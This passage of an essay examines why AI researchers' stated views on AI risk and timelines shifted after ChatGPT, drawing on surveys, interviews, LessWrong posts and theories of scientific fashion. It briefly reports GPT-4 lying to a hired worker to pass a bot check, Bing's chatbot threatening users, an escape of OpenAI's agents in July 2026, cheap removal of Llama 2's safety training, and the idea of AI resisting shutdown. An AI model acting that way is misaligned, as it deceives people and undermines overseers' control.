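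The survey also sampled only a small part of its intended group, researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 belonged to that group, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. People with strong opinions about AI's future may have been especially willing to take part.

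It is also unclear what the 36% were worried about. Comments suggested that some respondents had in mind a system that failed in unfamiliar conditions and set off weapons, according to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the organisers. A reader of the post objected that "plausible" could mean a probability of 1% or more to one person and "not impossible" to another. Among respondents who expected NLP to benefit the world, 32% still called a catastrophe plausible, so many of them probably didn't think it likely. But some people who disagreed with the statement said they would have accepted a less extreme comparison than nuclear war. Women (46%) and people from underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often, which Michael and colleagues thought might reflect the harm that existing technology had already done to those groups.

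Surveys are also an imperfect record of private belief. Michael and colleagues advise readers to treat the answers as something between belief and signalling, since a respondent may agree with a statement to side with one camp or to oppose what seems to be the received wisdom. Such answers would partly reflect the respondent's public position.

### Interviews with researchers in early 2022

A few months earlier, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had interviewed AI researchers about the future of the technology. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from those who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. Eighty-three agreed to share anonymised transcripts.

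Gates (2022) described 86 of the interviews in a talk that June. The invitations did not mention the risks of advanced AI, so that people who were already worried would not be more likely to accept. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked the researchers what excited and worried them about AI, and what the world might look like 50 or more years from now. The main questions were when AI might be able to do a job such as a chief executive's, whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether such systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

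Most of the researchers had not thought about what would happen 50 years ahead. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. People who have never considered a question have no opinion on it to conceal, so for many of these researchers, growing concern after ChatGPT would have had to come from thinking about the subject properly for the first time.

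Many of the interviewees agreed that systems might fail to do what their designers intended, partly because they had seen existing systems fail this way. They were much less willing to accept that an AI would resist being shut off. Among those who rejected the arguments, some said they couldn't see how current methods would lead to human-level AI, some expected engineers to find faults through testing, and others thought misuse by people was the bigger danger. These reasons look more like ordinary disagreement than timid conformity, although people can also pick up reasons from their colleagues without examining them.

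The setting may have affected the answers. Gates believes that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and often argued back, so polite interviewees may have conceded more than they believed. During the talk, Gates asked the audience the same questions, and they typed their answers into a chat. Almost everyone who answered the question about shutting off an AI agreed with the argument, and Gates remarked that the interviewees had been much less agreeable. The audience had chosen to attend and had just heard 20 minutes of arguments for the risk. They could also see one another's answers, whereas the interviewees answered alone.

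Gates also asked interviewees what opinions their colleagues would have about AI policy. This question wasn't about whether colleagues privately feared a catastrophe, so the interviews can't serve as a second test of pluralistic ignorance about the risk.

### Was dismissing the risk a form of conformity?

Before 2023, researchers who thought AI might be catastrophic had several reasons to keep quiet. Many of Gates's interviewees were frustrated that the public associated their work with *The Terminator*, and a colleague who talked about extinction could seem to encourage that association. Michael and colleagues point out that young researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they expect reviewers to dislike it. Some researchers also had to consider their employer, as Hinton did until he left Google.

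Enough researchers were already worried to account for much of the later public alarm. If the survey's respondents were typical of all 6,323 people who qualified, about 2,300 NLP researchers thought in mid-2022 that an AI catastrophe was plausible. That is more than six times the number of people from all fields who signed the extinction statement. About a hundred respondents held this view, so there were at least that many even if worried researchers were heavily overrepresented in the survey. AI Impacts surveys since 2016 had also found that many machine-learning researchers gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes.

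The comparison shows only that a list of that length could have appeared without anyone changing their mind. Calling a catastrophe plausible is a weaker claim than saying the world should treat the risk of extinction as a priority, and nobody has established how many of these researchers signed. The comparison also doesn't show that they had been hiding their views, since someone may think a disaster is possible and not mention it because they are busy with other work.

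Pluralistic ignorance is a particularly poor explanation of their silence. The average respondent expected more than a third of colleagues to agree about catastrophe, so worried researchers in general had little reason to think they were alone. Social pressure could still have kept them quiet, because arguing with most of your colleagues can be uncomfortable even when you know a third agree with you. The survey is therefore much weaker evidence against preference falsification than against pluralistic ignorance.

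A substantial minority of researchers probably already took the risk seriously, while a larger group had barely considered it. When speaking became easier, the minority could be heard almost at once, but the larger group still had to form an opinion, and social pressure may have influenced that opinion too.

### Sceptics who kept quiet

After 2023, the same pressures could instead have discouraged people from voicing doubts about the risk. The extinction statement had made concern respectable, and doubters might have worried about seeming reckless or ignorant.

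Sceptics generally kept speaking out. LeCun continued to dismiss the danger from one of the most prominent positions in the field, and Bender, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan all criticised the extinction statement publicly. Pressure to stay silent is more plausible in smaller groups. Kuran and Sunstein describe local reputational cascades, which change what members of a subgroup say in public without affecting the wider society. An organisation whose founders regard AI as an existential risk is an obvious place to look for one. A new employee there who thinks the danger is exaggerated may put off saying so.

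But the evidence from such places is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that colleagues voice fear privately. That could be true even if other colleagues hide doubts about the risk, because working for a company that sells AI while warning about it can make both opinions awkward to express.

The clearest sign that sceptics underestimated their own numbers comes from before ChatGPT. In the NLP survey, 83% of those who took a side rejected the claim that scaled-up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents' average prediction implied that only 53% would, the largest gap in the survey. Michael and colleagues concluded that popular discussion of scaling might not reflect what the research community thought. Many arguments that dangerous AI could arrive soon rely on further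 scaling, so a sceptic in 2022 might have felt more isolated than he was. But the claim in the survey was extreme, and a person could reject it and still expect scaling to produce dangerous systems. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that opinions might have changed since the release of GPT-4.

Agreement within an organisation can also arise without anyone hiding their views. People who think AI risk is nonsense rarely apply to work on preventing it, and those who stop believing in it tend to find other jobs. An AI safety team in which everyone is worried may therefore consist entirely of people who sincerely held that view before they met. Their agreement would still be weak evidence of what researchers elsewhere think, because the team recruited them partly for holding that view.

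## Fashion in scientific research

Scientific fashion is the movement of researchers into a topic because others are moving there and rewards follow, beyond the movement that the topic's results would explain. A researcher who never thinks about human extinction may work on AI safety because they need a thesis topic, a grant or a problem that looks solvable within a year. Their paper can be much the same as one by a researcher who fears extinction.

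Researchers who follow a fashion join a busy topic because it has more journals, jobs and money. They may learn nothing from their colleagues about whether the topic's central claim is true. In an information cascade, by contrast, people copy earlier choices because they treat them as evidence. As long as the grants last, a fashion may survive contrary evidence that would easily break a cascade. A rising number of papers therefore shows that researchers are spending more time on a topic, but it is only weak evidence of what they believe about it.

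The sociologist Diana Crane asked in the title of a 1969 article whether fashion in science exists. The question is reasonable because a real discovery also attracts many researchers. The sociologist Bernard Barber, in *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, complained that scientists exaggerate how common fashion is and use the word against fields they dislike. One critic attributed the growth of small-group research in American sociology to political timidity, without evidence that sociologists were neglecting larger questions. Barber thought new concepts and methods explained much of the growth. He also listed better access to data, new recruits, funds, university posts and the social problems of the day among the things that draw researchers into a field. Several of these usually operate together.

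### How a bandwagon grows

Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), studied American cancer research by interviewing scientists, students and funders and observing laboratories. She defines a scientific bandwagon as a large number of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. In this case, the approach combined the theory that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes, called oncogenes, with new techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA.

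Once molecular biologists had standardised the techniques, other laboratories could adopt them at a reasonable cost. The standard techniques also made projects easy to plan. One researcher described the steps as identifying a protein, then cloning and sequencing its gene. He said money for sequencing was always available, and that the result might not solve cancer but would give some information. A graduate student switched from immunology to oncogenes after his professor pointed out where the funding was.

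Fujimura argues that by 1984 researchers were joining the bandwagon primarily because it was a bandwagon. Many newcomers wanted to build a career and would have joined even if the work was unlikely to produce cures. But she also found intellectual excitement, because the techniques let biologists answer questions about animal cells that they couldn't answer any other way.

The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987, and its spending on them rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. But the agency had no oncogene category before 1983, so some of the increase may have come from researchers and administrators learning to use the new label.

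The theory turned out to be fruitful. Research on oncogenes later contributed to cancer drugs such as trastuzumab and imatinib, so people who joined to advance their careers were doing worthwhile research. But the number of researchers in the field in 1987 was poor evidence for the theory, because the jobs and grants would have attracted many of the same people if it had been wrong.

AI safety research after ChatGPT had some of the same attractions. A student with no view about human extinction could get access to a capable chatbot for a few dollars, write a set of harmful requests, count how many it answered and have a publishable result within months.

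### When another researcher helps

Scientists who work on a popular topic have more tools and money, but they also have to share the credit. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that this can make personal ambition useful to science. If every scientist works on whichever method looks best, nobody tries the alternative, which may be the one that works. Scientists who want a prize have a reason to try the alternative, because each person who joins the popular method reduces everyone else's chance of winning with it.

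Suppose there are six researchers and two topics, computer vision and AI safety, each with one important problem to solve. For a promising topic, the chance of solving the problem can approach 60% but never exceed it. The first researcher gets halfway to that ceiling, and each additional one halves the remaining gap. Everyone working on a topic is equally likely to be the person who solves its problem. (This is a version of one of Kitcher's formulas, with invented numbers.)

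| Researchers on the topic | Chance that someone solves the problem | Added by the last to join | Each researcher's chance of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 15 points | 22.5% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 7.5 points | 17.5% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 3.8 points | 14.1% |
| 5 | 58.1% | 1.9 points | 11.6% |
| 6 | 59.1% | 0.9 points | 9.8% |

At first, safety is hard to study because there are no suitable systems to test. The chance of solving its problem can't exceed 20%, so its percentages are a third of those in the table. Five researchers choose vision and one chooses safety. The safety researcher has a 10% chance of the credit, slightly better than the 9.8% she would have as the sixth person in vision. The six can expect to solve 0.68 problems, compared with 0.59 if everyone chose vision and 0.71 under the best arrangement, with four in vision and two in safety. Seeking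 individual credit therefore gives them most of the possible gain over all choosing vision.

Then new AI systems arrive and raise the ceiling for safety to 60%. Two researchers move from vision to safety because doing so raises the first one's chance of getting the credit from 11.6% to 22.5% and the second's from 14.1% to 17.5%. With three researchers on each topic, the expected number of problems solved rises from 0.88 to 1.05, the most the six can achieve. The move is therefore efficient, even though it didn't require anyone to change their mind about extinction or care about it.

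If funders double the reward for success in safety, two more people switch, leaving five in safety and one in vision. They add less than 6 percentage points to the chance of success in safety but take 22.5 points from the chance in vision. This crowding brings the expected number of problems solved back down to 0.88. Even if solving the safety problem is worth twice as much to society, three or four people in safety would be better than five.

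The increase from one to three safety researchers made good use of a new opportunity, but the increase from three to five was mostly waste. Someone who counted only safety researchers might describe both as healthy growth, because a count of people or papers doesn't measure how much each extra person adds.

There is some evidence that this amount can fall steeply. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) examined 25 years of publications on one research problem in sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5% of the eventual authors had published, so the early period had more than nine times as many innovations per new author as the later period. But the easiest discoveries may come first however many people join, and the early authors may have made some of the later innovations.

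Kitcher also considers topics on which early entrants achieve little until enough colleagues join them. Under his second formula, if a topic needs ten people to reach its ceiling, one person working alone reaches only 2.8% of it, while five together reach half. Each of the five then has more than three times the lone researcher's chance of the credit. Nobody wants to go first, so a promising topic can stay empty. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole group at once. A bandwagon could do the same, so a sudden rise in a topic's popularity may correct an earlier shortage of researchers rather than create an excess.

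Michael Strevens defends a similar view in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were, and he argues that this rule helps allocate effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the argument relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from checking results. A crowded field could therefore produce many new claims but few that anyone has tried to replicate.

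The model also assumes that researchers know how promising each topic is and how many others are working on it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of scientists' rough sense of whether a method is overcrowded or neglected. The assumption was probably least realistic in early 2023, when hardly anyone knew how much a safety researcher could learn from the new chatbots. Researchers also heard the exaggerated promises that Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, blames on technology leaders and the press.

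### Has AI safety research grown faster than AI research?

AI safety research was growing quickly before ChatGPT. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022 and that the field grew by 315% over those years. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of this period, so it can't explain the growth. AI safety articles still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

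A total of 30,000 must include much work unrelated to extinction, because researchers use "AI safety" for everything from preventing a future system from escaping human control to making a self-driving car recognise a stop sign in the rain. A search for "existential risk" would miss most technical papers, which rarely use the phrase. A search for "alignment" would find papers on AI alignment, but also on matching images to captions or comparing DNA sequences. Changing the search terms between two years can therefore create the appearance of growth or hide real growth.

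The rest of the field has also grown. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received about 10,400 submissions to its main track in 2022 and about 21,600 in 2025. If 2% of submissions had been about safety in both years, the number of safety submissions would have roughly doubled, from about 208 to 432, with no change in their share of the total. It is therefore much less certain that safety's share of AI research rose after ChatGPT than that the number of safety papers did.

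New places to publish are a less ambiguous sign that a field has gained status. The AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, had a special track for safe and robust AI in February 2023 and one for AI alignment in 2025. But papers for the 2023 track were due in August 2022, so the organisers created it before ChatGPT existed. Workshops on AI safety had also run alongside major AI conferences since at least 2019. The new tracks probably encouraged more people to work on safety, but they also gave authors a reason to describe existing work as safety research, as the new oncogene category may have done in 1983.

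Even a clear rise in safety's share of research would not show why researchers had moved into the field. Funding for safety work is one possible shared cause, since it can pay for new papers, workshops and posts at the same time.

### The change of subject on LessWrong

Counts of papers also can't show whether researchers took up different questions. Some evidence on this comes from LessWrong, an online forum founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, where people had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. A group of researchers analysed 884 posts with the forum's tags for AI risk or alignment, from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

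The researchers first read a small selection of posts closely and identified two ways of writing about risk. Abstract posts reasoned about future systems, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing an unrelated goal. Tangible posts discussed what people could do with existing systems, such as using a chatbot to write malicious software.

The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used a language model to measure how similar every post was to them. A post's score for each category was based 70% on its similarity to the closest example and 30% on its average similarity to all 32. The program put each post in the category with the higher score. To check the program, three people classified 40 posts by hand, then agreed on the right answers. The program matched those answers 85% of the time, while any two of the people had initially agreed about 80%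 of the time.

By this measure, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. The researchers also scored each post on a continuous scale and excluded the 45% or so that the program was least sure about. Among the rest, the average moved towards tangible risks by about 0.4 standard deviations. The change from before to after GPT-4 was smaller, at about 0.3, and was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the clearest posts.

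I think the shift is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. One of the example sentences for tangible risk is about getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Nobody could have mentioned ChatGPT before its release, so a later post could have scored as more tangible just for using the name, even if its argument was about a distant superintelligence. The accuracy check also covered only 40 posts. The program got 34 right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, they would have made the shift look smaller than it was, but the ChatGPT example suggests they may have been more common in one direction.

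The comparison also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from a trend already under way. The monthly averages seem to start rising before the release, which the researchers attribute to how they averaged the data.

The researchers conclude that most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, and they report an overlap of 94% when they include even the least certain classifications. That can't be 94% of the 454 people who wrote posts, because the program classified no more than about 350 posts as tangible. The overlap falls to 2.3% among the most clearly classified posts. Neither figure shows whether the change in subject came from established authors or newcomers.

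Members of LessWrong had worried about AI long before 2022. The shift therefore suggests that a community with settled interests turned to new material when it became available, and it is not evidence that concern spread to new people. Fashion could produce the same pattern if posts about ChatGPT attracted more readers and upvotes.

### Signs of fashion and signs of progress

If a topic grows mainly because it is fashionable, people will relabel old work to fit it. AI safety is vulnerable to this because its boundaries are vague. Since about 2013, researchers have studied small changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them, and an author could describe such work as security, robustness or AI safety depending on who was likely to review it. Someone could measure relabelling by comparing researchers' work before and after they began using the term "AI safety". If the methods and problems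 are the same, the growth is mostly in the label. But relabelling isn't always cynical, since a researcher may realise only later that her old problem matters for safety.

Shallow citation is another warning sign. Newcomers to a fashionable topic may mention its founding works without using anything in them. *Management knowledge in the mirror* finds that research on management fashions cites earlier theories of fashion only "ceremonially". Citation totals don't reveal the problem, because they count ceremonial and serious citations equally. A better test is whether a paper uses an earlier method, repeats an earlier experiment or tries to answer an earlier objection.

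People also tend to leave a fashionable topic quickly. The physicist David Ruelle, quoted in *Scientific fads and fashions* (2011), complained that subjects such as chaos and string theory become fashionable for a few years, attract swarms of people who care more about success than about the ideas, and are then dropped. Some fashions last for decades, though. *Intellectual Fads in Political Science* follows research on how people acquire their political views and on who holds power in local communities. Both topics began in the 1950s, peaked in the 1970s and declined in the 1980s. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, it is too early to tell whether researchers will leave AI safety in the same way.

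A field's decline may also have little to do with the quality of its ideas. Barber describes how German universities created chairs in physiology in the mid-nineteenth century. Twenty-six scientists were first appointed to these chairs between 1855 and 1874, but only nine were in the next twenty years, because the chairs were full and their holders stayed for decades. Ambitious young scientists went into hygiene and psychiatry, where universities were creating posts. The number of discoveries relevant to physiology fell from 321 in the first period to 232 in the second, a much smaller drop than in appointments. If researchers leave AI safety when its grants run out, that will show that money mattered to them without showing that the problems were imaginary.

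The best sign of progress is that later researchers use and correct earlier results. A fashionable field can have many papers without this, especially if journals reward novelty over replication. Replication is particularly difficult in AI safety because companies update or withdraw their models, so other researchers can't always repeat an experiment on the same system. The field does, however, have methods that researchers have developed over many years. Training a system on human judgements of its behaviour, for example, was a research technique in 2017 and later became part of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. That is cumulative progress in controlling AI systems, but it is compatible with either a high or a low estimate of the risk.

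One argument against fashion as the explanation is that the new systems made new experiments possible. One of the LessWrong posts reported removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large language model whose parameters Meta had made public, with a single graphics processor and less than $200. The modified model kept its useful abilities but no longer refused harmful requests. Nobody could have done this in 2021, because the model did not exist. Barber gives earlier examples of technology that made new research possible, such as the telescope, the electron microscope and the rockets that opened up space science. We should expect a sudden rush into a field when researchers get a new instrument.

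Better instruments can explain why researchers might move quickly and together without imitating one another, but they don't rule out fashion. Oncogene research had both new instruments and a bandwagon, and the instruments helped make the bandwagon attractive. The new language models made experiments possible in translation, education, medicine and many other subjects, as well as in safety. If better instruments were the whole explanation, research on the models' safety should have grown about as fast as other research using the models. Faster growth would suggest a further cause, such as fashion, new money or a belief that the safety problems had become more urgent.

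## What the new AI systems gave reason to believe

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, anyone who followed AI closely had seen two and a half years of evidence that language models were improving quickly. How much a person should have changed their mind in 2023 depends on how much of that evidence they had already seen, and on whether the evidence was about when powerful machines would arrive or how dangerous they would be.

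### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Brown and colleagues described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples, with no further training for the task. When people guessed whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Earlier that year, Kaplan and colleagues had found that models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as developers added data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. An informed observer in 2020 therefore had some reason to think that one general method might keep improving as long as companies were willing to pay for it.

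GPT-3 was poor at problems that take several steps. In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a model with about three times as many parameters. It solved 58% of a set of primary-school maths problems when researchers prompted it to write out its working, and it could explain why an unfamiliar joke was funny. These results were evidence that larger models could do more than produce more fluent text.

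ChatGPT added less evidence for someone who already knew all this. OpenAI had trained it on human judgements of its answers, a method the company had applied to GPT-3 and published months before. The main news was that people wanted to use it. Demand attracts investment, so it gives some indirect evidence about when more powerful systems will arrive.

Besides its bar exam result, GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors on MMLU, a test that Dan Hendrycks, later the director of the Center for AI Safety, devised with colleagues in 2020. The test has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics, and someone guessing at random would score about 25%.

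| Model | Announced | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 43.9% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT | November 2022 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% |

OpenAI published the GPT-3.5 score alongside GPT-4's, and may have tested a different version from the one people first used in ChatGPT. Still, by this measure ChatGPT did about as well as a model that Google had described almost eight months earlier.

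None of these scores shows that a machine could run a laboratory or carry out a plan that takes months. Exam questions favour a system trained on much of the internet, and some of those questions may have been in the training data. A researcher who thought human-level AI required long-term planning or learning from experience could have accepted every number in the table and changed their view only a little.

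### Old abilities and new users

The table contains the best argument for the salience view. If ChatGPT's abilities were mostly public knowledge by April 2022, the sudden rise in concern after November looks like a response to publicity. Yann LeCun said in January 2023 that the techniques behind ChatGPT were not particularly innovative, and he was largely right about that.

But the public hardly knew about the earlier systems, and few people had used them. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and Google did not let outside developers use PaLM until March 2023. Reading about a model also gives weaker evidence than trying it, because a company can choose its best examples for a paper. People who typed in their own questions could check whether the impressive answers were typical.

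A calculation with invented numbers shows how differently two people could reasonably react. Both start with a 20% probability that machines able to do most office work will arrive within twenty years. Suppose that GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for this claim and that ChatGPT has a ratio of 1.1. The person who follows the field moves to 27% after GPT-3 in 2020, 36% after PaLM in April 2022 and 38% after ChatGPT. The other person hears about none of these systems until she tries ChatGPT. She then reads about the earlier ones and goes from 20% to 38% in a week, reaching the same estimate as the first person. GPT-4 then moves both of them to 48%.

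The ratio for each new model has to account for what earlier models had already shown. Someone who had seen GPT-3 and trusted the scaling results would have expected something like PaLM whether or not human-level machines were close, so that person would have learned less from PaLM. GPT-4 was more informative for those who had expected scaling to stop working.

### Arrival and danger

All of this is about when powerful machines will arrive. HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 55% chance of arriving by 2070 and that, if it does, there is a 10% chance it will cause an existential catastrophe by then. Her estimate of the risk by 2070 is 5.5%. If she raises the chance of arrival to 70% after seeing new systems, her estimate of the risk rises to 7%.

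Now suppose a pollster asks her about the risk with no deadline. If she has always been 95% sure that HLMI will arrive eventually, her answer is 9.5% before and after the new systems appeared. She has learned a lot about when HLMI will arrive, but the pollster would see no change in her concern.

Joseph Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI multiplies six probabilities in a similar way. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of system by 2070. The other five factors, such as whether people would deploy misaligned systems and whether those systems would gain enough power to disempower humanity, come to about 8% together, so the product of all six is about 5%. Even if GPT-4 had made him certain that such systems could be built by then, his total would have risen only to about 8%. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, he added a note putting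 his estimate at more than 10%, so he must already have raised at least one of the other five probabilities.

The systems of 2022 and 2023 also gave mixed evidence about danger. An old worry was that a powerful machine would take its instructions literally and do something terrible that nobody had intended. ChatGPT usually understood what people meant, which made that kind of accident seem less likely. But a system can understand what people want without having the same goals. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release, it told a worker it had hired online that it had poor eyesight, which was a lie, so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. That test was partly staged and the harm was trivial. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is much better evidence about whether developers can control their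 systems than anything available in 2023.

An earlier arrival can also raise the danger, because it leaves less time to prepare. A person could therefore reasonably become more worried about both the timing and the danger after seeing evidence that was only about timing.

### What researchers told AI Impacts

The longest series of surveys on these questions comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same across the first three rounds. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This round was smaller than the 2023 survey, although AI Impacts calls it the largest such survey at the time. The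 Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the main figures.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Extinction or similar, general question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The last column covers future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no time limit. The 2024 team received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) changed it to 2060 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* after cleaning the data again.

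In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited only authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The later rounds added four other venues. Changing who is surveyed can produce a false trend. But where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 survey had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is probably real.

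The shift also came oddly late. The expected date had hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although PaLM was already public by the 2022 one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, in which researchers likewise saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although that could easily be chance. GPT-3 and PaLM therefore had no visible effect on researchers' forecasts, which then moved by more than a decade in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

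Someone who favours the learning explanation can reply that GPT-4 was much stronger evidence than PaLM, or that most researchers had not absorbed the earlier results. The second reply fits Vael Gates's interviews in early 2022, in which most researchers had not thought about what would happen 50 years ahead. But if that reply is correct, the salience view is partly right too, because something had to make researchers start thinking that far ahead.

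The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Researchers in 2023 expected 21 of these sooner and 11 later, and the average date moved only one year earlier. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027. If researchers had mainly learned about specific abilities from the new systems, we might expect a bigger change in the task forecasts. Perhaps they learned that a single system could do many things, which matters more for HLMI than for any one task, but a general change of mood could produce the same pattern.

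The changes in these forecasts deserve more trust than the dates themselves. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. Other respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, but their 50% date was 2116. Yet the forecasts moved earlier however the question was asked. The date for all occupations had been 2164 in 2022, and by 2024 it was 2098. Even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

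### Did researchers become more afraid?

Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. The median answer to the general extinction question was 5% in both years. For a version about humans failing to control AI, the median was 10% in both years, and the mean fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.4%.

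Another question comes closer to measuring how dangerous respondents think HLMI would be if it arrived, because it tells them to assume that it will exist. They divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. It was still 5% in 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Opinions about how quickly AI would surpass humans after HLMI also barely changed.

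This is close to what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic if researchers learned about timing but not about danger. It also counts against the idea that fear swept through the profession in 2023, since the survey took place five months after the extinction statement. The share of researchers who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that it had barely changed in 2023, at 70%.

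The median on the general extinction question then doubled to 10% in 2024, but a median can jump this much when only a few people change their answers, because most people answer such questions with round numbers. For example, if 48 out of 100 people say 10% or more and the other 52 say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If three of the 52 then change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

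The mean is less sensitive to rounding, and it rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If about half the 2024 respondents got the general question, as in 2023, and their answers were as spread out as before, the rise is about twice its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in twenty, and a change in who responded could also explain it. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in 2024, but that figure combines all three versions of the extinction question, so it isn't comparable with the 2023 result for the general question alone. Researchers probably became a little more worried in 2024, but not nearly twice as worried.

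They also disagreed widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in the December 2024 answers, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or lower and a quarter put it at 25% or higher. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair description of the numbers, but someone who had assumed that no expert took the risk seriously would still learn something from them.

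### Who answers, and what they mean by 5%

When 85 or 90% of the people invited don't reply, those who do may be unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection, a survey of people who came to an event about the subject at Harvard. People who choose to attend such an event are clearly not representative of others. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts one was between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. They also differed from the researchers in other ways, and they answered more than two years later, after further progress in AI.

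AI Impacts took precautions against this. It wrote to every author it could find, paid respondents, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left when extinction came up. The strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, so the headline figure can't be due to people who were already committed to worrying about AI. Respondents may still have differed from non-respondents in some other way that matters, especially in 2024, when the response rate was lowest. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably also under-represented that year, because their employers publish less than they used to.

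The 5% figure also may not mean one chance in twenty. Grace and colleagues mention research by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers may be less suggestible because they work with numbers, but the result is a good reason not to treat the 5% as a measurement. This problem matters less for comparisons over time, as long as people misuse the scale in the same way each year.

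Someone can also give extinction a substantial probability and still worry more about other things. Portfolio describes another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

### Hinton's and Bengio's reasons

Surveys of different people each year can't show why any individual moved. Hinton and Bengio both explained their own changes of mind at length.

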